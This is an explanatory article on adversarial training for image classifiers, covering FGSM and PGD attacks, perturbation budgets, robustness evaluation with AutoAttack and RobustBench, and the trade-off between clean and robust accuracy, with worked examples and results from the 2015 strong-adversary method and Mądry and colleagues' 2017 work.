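# Adversarial training with a strong adversary and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy

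## Adversarial examples, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is a machine learning method that trains a model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to make it fail. At every training step, an attack searches for new alterations that work against the current model. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers. It makes them much harder to fool, but it also usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers still disagree about what causes this trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

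### Classifiers, loss and the decision boundary

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of pixel values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes one score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ, and a neural network often has millions of them.

Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model does badly on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The model converts its scores to probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is near 0 when that probability is near 1, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. For each of many batches of images, the training procedure computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that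 raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Standard training uses only unaltered images.

Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet and the top two scores tie. If an image is close to the boundary, a small change to its pixel values can change the predicted class.

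Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Each pixel has three colour values, so one image is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet consists of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ordinary networks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) correctly classified 99.3% of MNIST images, 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 78.0% of ImageNet images, which gives a fair idea of the datasets' relative difficulty.

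### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. Because the exact minimum is hard to find, they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels a wombat once almost imperceptible noise is added.

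Random noise harms a classifier far less than adversarial changes of the same size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run.

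A much cheaper attack followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack computes the gradient with respect to the image once, keeping the parameters fixed. It then moves each pixel value up or down by ε, according to the sign of the gradient for that value. In MNIST, nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, and a person can still read the digits after an attack with ε = 0.25. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of these altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

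### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is sufficient to cause adversarial examples if the input has many dimensions. Researchers had earlier attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Take a classifier with a single linear score, w·x + b, that predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Add a change δ in which no input moves by more than ε. The score shifts by w·δ, a sum of terms wᵢδᵢ, and no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|. Setting δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ) reaches the maximum in every term at once, so the largest possible shift is

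$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \,\|w\|_1$$

Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 numbers, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 0.031. Changing one number shifts the score by at most 0.00031, but changing all of them can shift it by about 0.95. An attacker who gives each change the opposite sign to its weight can therefore push a score of 0.8 below zero. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller, which is why noise is a poor attack. The worst-case shift also grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each one stays the same.

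For a deep network the argument is only approximate, because it treats the loss as linear near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that the approximation is good, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against it. Many common networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie on the same piece. In the paper's tests they did not, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for linear classifiers and shows why dimension matters, but it can't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks. Where the loss curves, a single step may miss the worst alteration, and an attack that takes many small steps, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), can do better.

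### Perturbation budgets

A claim of robustness means little without a limit on what the attacker may do. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted these for its public benchmark. Digital images commonly store brightness in 255 steps, so 8/255 (about 0.031) lets every colour value change by up to eight steps. Papers on MNIST often allow 0.3 because MNIST's images are nearly pure black and white.

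For the linear score, the largest shift under an ℓ2 budget is ε times the Euclidean length of w. With the weights above and ε = 0.5, this is about 0.28, less than a third of what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Neither budget contains the other, though. An ℓ2 attacker may change a single pixel value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection against an attacker who uses a different measure.

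Researchers choose ε small enough that the true label should stay the same, so any change in the prediction counts as a mistake. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation of the image, for example, can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

### Two accuracies and the min-max objective

Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed alterations, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. An image counts against robust accuracy if the model misclassifies the original, or if it classifies the original correctly but some allowed alteration moves the image across the decision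 boundary.

Standard training minimises the average loss on images as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

D is the distribution of images and labels, and E is an average over it. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to a given image that most raises the loss of a fixed model. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst cases. FGSM attempts the inner maximisation in one step. Robust accuracy is a count of correct answers, which gives no useful gradient, so the objective uses a smooth loss instead.

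A model with a very small worst-case loss would have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, because the loss on an unaltered image is never larger than the worst loss within the perturbation budget. The two conflict when training cannot get the worst-case loss that low. A change to the parameters can then improve the worst cases while making some unaltered images harder to classify.

### How researchers test robust accuracy

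Robust accuracy cannot be computed exactly in practice for networks of any useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it under these norms is NP-hard (roughly, no known method avoids an explosion in running time) even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore attack every test image and count those still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but an attack may fail only because it is weak, so the share of images that remain correct is an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure.

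For years, weak attacks led researchers to overestimate how robust their defences were. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished defences that remove adversarial examples from those that only make them hard to find. They retested published defences with stronger attacks, including one that needs no gradients. A defence that filtered noise out of ImageNet images fell from 75% accuracy under the original attack to 0% in the retest, and one for CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues stayed at 47%.

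Athalye and colleagues found the same pattern in nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference. Seven of them relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence left an attack without a usable gradient to follow. For example, a defence might put a non-differentiable clean-up step in front of the network, which blocks a gradient-based attack. To get around this, the researchers ran the clean-up step as usual but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. With this and similar methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

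In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidelines for testing defences and observed that others had quickly refuted most papers proposing them. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more defences, although the inventors had all tried to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence.

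Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

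Using a variety of attacks matters because a single attack can fail even when the network is vulnerable. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD with a different loss reduced it to zero. The defence's paper had reported 31.4%. Croce and Hein tested 49 models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models, but was only three points for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

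Later results show the same gap between accuracy under one strong attack and accuracy under several. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. One classifier had 42.3% accuracy under PGD and 38.8% under AutoAttack, and another had 48.4% and 42.4%.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models and ranks them on a public leaderboard. It excludes designs that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust, such as classifiers that make random choices while running. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, which fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made against the network it was built from.

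Using a single budget ε is a separate weakness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that moving ε away from the benchmark's value changed the rank of nearly every defence they compared. Small differences in rank therefore deserve little weight, though a difference of forty points at the standard budget deserves more.

### The price in clean accuracy

On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a network with standard training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The two networks differ somewhat in size, but the trade-off is clear, with clean accuracy about 7.6 points lower and robust accuracy 44 points higher in the second network.

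Papers on robust models often leave out a standard model for comparison, which makes the loss of clean accuracy hard to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard models, in nearly all cases of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget.

Training on altered inputs does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into training on MNIST, and the error on unaltered digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. How much clean accuracy do robust models lose, and does the loss come from the images themselves, from having too few of them, or from the way the model learns?

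## The 2015 method of learning with a strong adversary

In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) introduced one of the first min-max versions of adversarial training and reported early measurements of how much it reduced clean accuracy. They objected that earlier researchers had added adversarial examples to training as a heuristic, without analysis showing that the result would be robust. They instead defined the goal as low loss under the worst allowed change to each image, then derived a training procedure from it. The procedure needs a fast way to find damaging changes, so they began with an attack.

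### The shortest route to a mistake

Let α₁, …, α_K be the probabilities that the network's last layer, a softmax, gives to the K classes. Suppose the network correctly assigns image x to class y. The attack computes the Jacobian H, whose j-th row, H_j, lists how fast α_j changes as each pixel value changes. After a small change r to the image, the probability of class j is roughly α_j + H_j·r.

For class j to overtake class y, the change must close the gap between their probabilities, so (H_j − H_y)·r must be at least α_y − α_j. The smallest change that does this has size

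$$\|r_{(j)}\| = \frac{\alpha_y - \alpha_j}{\|H_j - H_y\|_*}$$

The star marks the dual norm, which is the largest dot product a vector can have with any change of size 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is also the Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of absolute values, as it was for the linear score in the previous section. The attack computes this size for every wrong class and keeps the smallest.

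Suppose a toy classifier has two input values and three classes. For one input, it gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and class 1 is correct. The rows of its Jacobian at this input are H₁ = (0.1, −0.4), H₂ = (0.4, 0) and H₃ = (−0.5, 0.4). The calculation below uses an ℓ2 budget.

| Wrong class j | Gap α₁ − α_j | H_j − H₁ | Length of H_j − H₁ | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
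| 3 | 0.5 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Class 2 is the runner-up, but class 3 takes a smaller step to reach because its probability catches up with class 1's twice as fast as class 2's does. The attack therefore uses r = (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The approximate probabilities become 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41, so classes 1 and 3 tie, and a slightly longer step in that direction causes a mistake.

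In a real network the probabilities do not change linearly, so the step may stop short of the decision boundary or overshoot it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), published in the same month, uses the same formula but applies it repeatedly, recomputing the gradients at each new point until the label changes. This usually took fewer than three rounds.

### Training on the worst case

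The training objective is the one that Mądry and colleagues studied in 2017, with a sum over the training images in place of the average:

$$\min_g \sum_i \max_{\|r_i\|\le c} \ell\big(g(x_i + r_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here g is the network and c is the perturbation budget, written as ε in other papers. ℓ is a surrogate loss, a smooth function such as cross-entropy used in place of the number of mistakes.

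Gradient descent needs the derivative of each inner maximum with respect to the parameters θ, which looks awkward because the worst change r* itself depends on θ. Proposition 3 of the paper removes the difficulty. If L(θ) is the maximum of h(r, θ) over all allowed r, then almost everywhere

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}(\theta_0) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}(r^*, \theta_0)$$

The method finds the worst change for the current parameters, holds it fixed, and differentiates as usual. The proof assumes that h is differentiable almost everywhere and that L is Lipschitz-continuous, which limits how fast it can change. For example, suppose a classifier has one positive weight w, one input x and a score that should be high. The worst change is r = −c, which gives a score of w(x − c), with derivative x − c. Differentiating w(x + r) with r held at −c gives the same derivative, because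 −c is still the worst change when w changes slightly. Mądry and colleagues later justified the same step with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation.

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, objected that the step drops a term from the full derivative, namely the slope of the loss in r multiplied by the rate at which r* changes with θ. They argued that the term should be kept because this slope is generally not zero when the worst change uses the whole budget. The objection is wrong for an exact maximum, because the loss slopes upwards only in the direction that leads out of the allowed set, while r* can move only along the edge of that set, so the product is zero. The objection is stronger in practice, where r* is an estimate.

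For each batch of images, the training procedure (Algorithm 2 in the paper) does the following:

1. It runs each image forwards and backwards through the current network to obtain gradients with respect to the pixel values.
2. It uses them to estimate the most damaging direction r*.
3. It moves the image the full distance c in that direction and keeps the original label.
4. It updates the parameters on the altered images only.

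The unaltered images serve only as starting points for the attack. An experiment in *Machine vs Machine* (2017) shows why it helps to make new altered images at every step. An MNIST network trained on one fixed round of FGSM examples resisted those examples but not a new round made against the trained network. After 80 rounds of alternating attack and retraining, it was moderately robust to the next round.

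Huang and colleagues also tried a variant that perturbed a hidden layer. They treated the lower layers as a function that represents the image and the upper layers as a classifier of that representation. The attack altered the output of the lower layers by up to c, and training then updated both parts of the network.

### A cheaper attack for training

The shortest-route attack needs gradients for every class, so with K classes it takes K times as much computation as an attack that uses only the gradient of the loss, or ten times as much on MNIST. Huang and colleagues cited lack of time and trained with the loss-gradient attack.

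The cheaper attack ignores the rival classes and only tries to lower the probability of the correct one. Cross-entropy depends on α_y alone and rises as α_y falls, so the worst change under the linear approximation is

$$r^* = -c\,\frac{H_y}{\|H_y\|_2}\ \ (\ell_2), \qquad r^* = -c\,\operatorname{sign}(H_y)\ \ (\ell_\infty)$$

The ℓ∞ version is FGSM. The paper prints both formulas without the minus sign. As printed, they would raise the probability of the correct class. This is probably a misprint, because the derivation minimises that probability and the attack reduced accuracy in the experiments.

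In the toy example, a step of length 0.5 that is faster to compute lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.39, but class 3 reaches only 0.35, so the classifier is still right. (With the sign as printed, class 1 would rise to 0.81.) Causing a mistake this way takes a step of about 0.54 instead of 0.5. The difference was also small in tests on MNIST. The shortest-route attack reduced the accuracy of LeNet, a small convolutional network, slightly more than the faster ℓ2 attack did at the same size. Both reduced accuracy far more than FGSM, but the comparison measured every change by its Euclidean length, which puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it is designed for ℓ∞.

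### What the adversary does to logistic regression

Logistic regression is simple enough to solve the inner maximisation exactly. It converts a linear score w·x into a probability for one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The best an attacker can do is subtract c‖w‖* from every margin, so training minimises

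$$\sum_i \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y_i\, w\cdot x_i + c\|w\|_*\big)\Big)$$

Huang and colleagues proved that this problem is still convex, so every local minimum is a global one. They then looked at the extra loss that the attacker adds to the ordinary loss, which works as a regulariser, a term that penalises some parameter values. Common regularisers penalise large weights whatever the data, but this one depends on the data and is not convex. With a single point x = 1, y = 1 and c = 0.5, the extra loss for positive w is log(1 + e^(−w/2)) − log(1 + e^(−w)). It rises from 0 at w = 0 to about 0.19 at w = 2, then falls below 0.01 by w = 10, which a convex function cannot do.

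The penalty fades because a large w puts even the altered point safely on the correct side. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed this fading for ℓ∞ attacks and contrasted it with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights that does not fade. When they applied weight decay to the first layer of an MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. They also warned that the adversarial penalty is not guaranteed to fade, and that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly.

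The adversary's effect also depends on how its budget c compares with the gap between the classes. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up w always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues showed that training against the adversary guarantees a bounded solution if the gap is narrower than 2c, because no linear classifier can then keep every training point at least c away from the boundary. If the gap is wider than 2c, a linear classifier can classify every training point correctly under every allowed change, so clean and robust accuracy need not conflict on the training data.

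### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments used an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues used three attacks to make new altered images against each trained network, and the shortest-route attack lowered accuracy the most every time. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under that attack, in per cent. Dropout switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using averages over each batch. Both are standard techniques unrelated to attacks.

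| Training method | MNIST, two hidden layers | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.7 / 7.4 | 99.1 / 50.1 | 85.0 / 41.0 | 88.7 / 73.8 |
| Standard with dropout | 98.2 / 19.3 | 99.2 / 48.9 | 88.1 / 46.6 | 89.5 / 68.7 |
| Goodfellow's mixed objective | 99.1 / 83.6 | 99.4 / 90.4 | 85.6 / 73.4 | 88.6 / 75.4 |
| Strong adversary | 99.0 / 86.2 | 99.3 / 96.3 | 86.4 / 75.0 | 89.0 / 75.9 |
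| Strong adversary, hidden layer | 98.6 / 64.6 | – | – | 83.2 / 57.4 |

The researchers saw no trade-off between robustness and accuracy on MNIST. The two-hidden-layer networks are a poor test because the standard one had 100 units in each hidden layer and the adversarially trained one had 500. The LeNet comparison is fairer. Its clean accuracy was 99.34% with the strong adversary and 99.22% with dropout alone, a difference of 12 images in 10,000, which could easily be chance.

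"Learning with a Strong Adversary" reports a small decrease in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training there included dropout, so the right baseline is standard training with dropout. Compared with that baseline, training with the strong adversary lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raised accuracy under attack by 28.4 points. With batch normalisation, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points and accuracy under attack rose by 7.2. On a test set of 10,000 images, a drop of 1.7 points is larger than sampling noise would normally produce, but a drop of 0.5 may not be.

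Perturbing a hidden layer was worse on both counts. Huang and colleagues found that a small change to the image grew much larger by the time it reached the hidden layer, so resisting small changes there gave limited protection. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a related problem when hidden values were unbounded. The networks made those values so large that the fixed perturbation became negligible.

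### Clean images, labels and predictions

Several research groups proposed similar objectives at about the same time. The objectives differ mainly in how they treat the unaltered image. Let y be the correct label, p the network's probabilities on the unaltered image and p̃ its probabilities on the altered one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(a‖b) measures how far the probabilities b are from a, and D(y‖p) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Huang and colleagues minimised the largest value of D(y‖p̃) over alterations within the budget.

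Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mix of D(y‖p) and D(y‖p̃), with p̃ computed on an FGSM example. This reduced a network's error on FGSM-altered MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change. Including clean images in the objective did not improve clean accuracy in the 2015 CIFAR-10 tests, where the mixed objective gave 85.6% and the strong-adversary method, which trains on altered images alone, gave 86.4%. The strong-adversary method was also slightly more accurate under attack, but part of that lead may come from using ℓ2 changes in training when the test attacks were also measured in ℓ2.

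Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, had dropped clean examples from training a month earlier. His algorithm trains only on FGSM examples, so it matches Algorithm 2 with the attack that needs less computation and an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation. Huang and colleagues derived the procedure from a min-max objective, while Nøkland presented it as an extension of ordinary training and mainly wanted to reduce errors on unaltered images. The extra pass through the network increased his computing time per epoch (one run through the training data) by roughly 70%.

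In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) added the largest value of D(p‖p̃) within the budget to the ordinary loss D(y‖p). The added term penalises any change in the network's predictions, whether or not they were correct. TRADES later used this idea to defend against attacks. The term needs no labels, so training can also use unlabelled images. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, the method had an error of 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for a plain network trained on the labelled digits alone. With all the labels, the error was 0.637%, compared with 0.708% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 1.11% for a plain network. These errors are on unaltered digits, and the paper did not test the networks against attacks.

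*Understanding Adversarial Training*, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), is the most similar work and appeared in the same month. They reached the same min-max objective through robust optimisation, a field that looks for solutions that still work when the input data are slightly wrong. Their algorithm alternates between one step that changes the image to raise the loss and one that changes the parameters to lower it, and they expected it to take twice as long as standard training. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10. Nøkland's results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. With one way of preparing the images, FGSM training reduced a convolutional network's error from 14.50% to 13.62%, but with another it raised the error from 15.65% to 17.09%.

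### Why the early tests showed so little cost

All min-max training in 2015 used a one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear around the image. Under this approximation, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the perturbation budget c times the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Ororbia and colleagues showed that the adversarial training methods of the time all penalise this gradient in some form. If the loss is curved near the image, a network can have a small gradient at the image and still have adversarial examples within the budget.

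Huang and colleagues trained on one-step examples and then measured robustness with three attacks that also use a single linear approximation at the unaltered image, so their tests could miss the same weaknesses as their training. In their results, batch normalisation alone raised the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, almost as high as adversarial training did. Batch normalisation probably made the one-step attacks less effective rather than making the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found direct evidence that one-step tests are misleading. To fool a network on most CIFAR-10 images, FGSM needed changes four to five times as large as those their repeated attack found, and measuring robustness with FGSM exaggerated the benefit of adversarial training.

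Small budgets also helped to limit the loss of accuracy on MNIST. A change of ℓ2 length 1.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels moves each pixel by about 0.05, while later papers often allow 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 0.5, which the public benchmark still uses for ℓ2, so its size cannot explain the small loss there. The weak adversary is the more likely reason.

Larger changes to the training images hurt clean accuracy in experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who trained existing networks for five more epochs on altered images only. One CIFAR-10 network's error on unaltered images fell from 11.5% to 11.2% with the small changes from their own attack, but rose to 21.2% with the larger FGSM changes. This was not full adversarial training, because they reused the same altered images in every epoch, but it suggests that the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the size of the changes.

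The evaluation by Shaham and colleagues was weaker still. Their main test sets consisted of images altered to fool the original network, and their only attack on the retrained networks was FGSM. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that one of their results, 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, cannot be real robust accuracy. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. FGSM did not find this alteration. Both 2015 teams had considered the exact inner maximisation too hard to solve and used a single step instead.

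## Training against a multi-step adversary

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single attack step with many small ones and found the inner maximisation easier to approximate than earlier researchers had assumed. Their CIFAR-10 networks kept close to half their accuracy under attacks that reduced the accuracy of FGSM-trained networks to zero. But Mądry's networks lost much more accuracy on clean images than the networks in the 2015 tests.

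### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it, which for an ℓ∞ budget means clipping the change to each input coordinate to between −ε and ε. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface.

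Suppose an image has two pixel values, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.06. For changes δ₁ and δ₂, let the loss be 1 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 20δ₁δ₂, so its gradient is (2 − 20δ₂, 1 − 20δ₁). At the unaltered image both entries are positive. FGSM therefore raises both pixels by 0.1, which gives a loss of 1.1. PGD, starting from the random point (0.02, −0.02), proceeds as follows:

| Step | Gradient | Changes after the step | Changes after projection | Loss |
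|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.4, 0.6) | (0.08, 0.04) | (0.08, 0.04) | 1.14 |
| 2 | (1.2, −0.6) | (0.14, −0.02) | (0.10, −0.02) | 1.22 |

After the first step, the second entry of the gradient is negative, so the second step lowers the second pixel. That step also takes the first pixel over the limit, and the projection brings it back to 0.10. Two more steps reach (0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 1.3, the highest value within the budget.

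Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps of size 2/255 and ε = 8/255, and on MNIST with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3. They ran the attack once per image in each epoch, since the next epoch would use a new random start.

### Many maxima with similar losses

The loss surface of a real network has many local maxima, and PGD could stop at a poor one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different points, with perturbations nearly at right angles, but the final losses were close together and had no extreme outliers. Mądry's group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

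The experiment cannot rule out a rare maximum with a much higher loss. But AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 network's measured robust accuracy by only three points, so PGD had missed few successful attacks.

### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

As in the 2015 method, training holds the alteration fixed while it updates the parameters. Danskin's theorem says when this is justified. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image, and let δ*(θ) be the set of all alterations that reach it. If the loss has a continuous gradient in θ and the allowed set is closed and bounded, then moving the parameters in direction h changes φ at the rate

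$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

When a single alteration is worst, this reduces to the gradient formula of Huang and colleagues.

Neural networks only roughly meet these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds local maxima rather than the true maximum. They argued that the theorem still holds for a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least lowers the loss at that adversarial example. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the update can be misleading if the alteration is far from the worst one.

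When several alterations tie for worst, a step against the loss gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues wrongly stated that such a step always lowers it, and *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To illustrate, a model with two parameters might have two equally bad alterations, A and B, with loss gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step of size η against A's gradient lowers the loss at A by 5η but raises it at B by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises. A step in direction (0, −1) would lower both losses. Exact ties are presumably rare, but the 100,000 restarts suggest that near-ties are common.

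Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update direction, which made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they said current theory could not explain why. The main support for the ordinary update is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training.

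### Robustness, clean accuracy and network size

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one narrow and one wide, in three ways. The networks had the same design, but the wide one's layers were ten times as wide. All figures are percentages, and the attacks used ε = 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
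| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, and these changes are so restricted in form that a network can learn to recognise the label from them. Training on FGSM images lowered the networks' accuracy on unaltered images by about five percentage points and did not make them more robust to PGD.

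PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and by 7.9 in the wide one. Mądry and colleagues explained geometrically why network size matters. A simple boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed alterations around the points, and separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary.

After PGD training, some small MNIST networks predicted the same digit for every image, although standard training made the same networks accurate. A network that ignores the image and gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3 whatever the attacker does. If a network is too simple to achieve a lower worst-case loss, moving away from a constant answer would not reduce the loss that PGD training minimizes.

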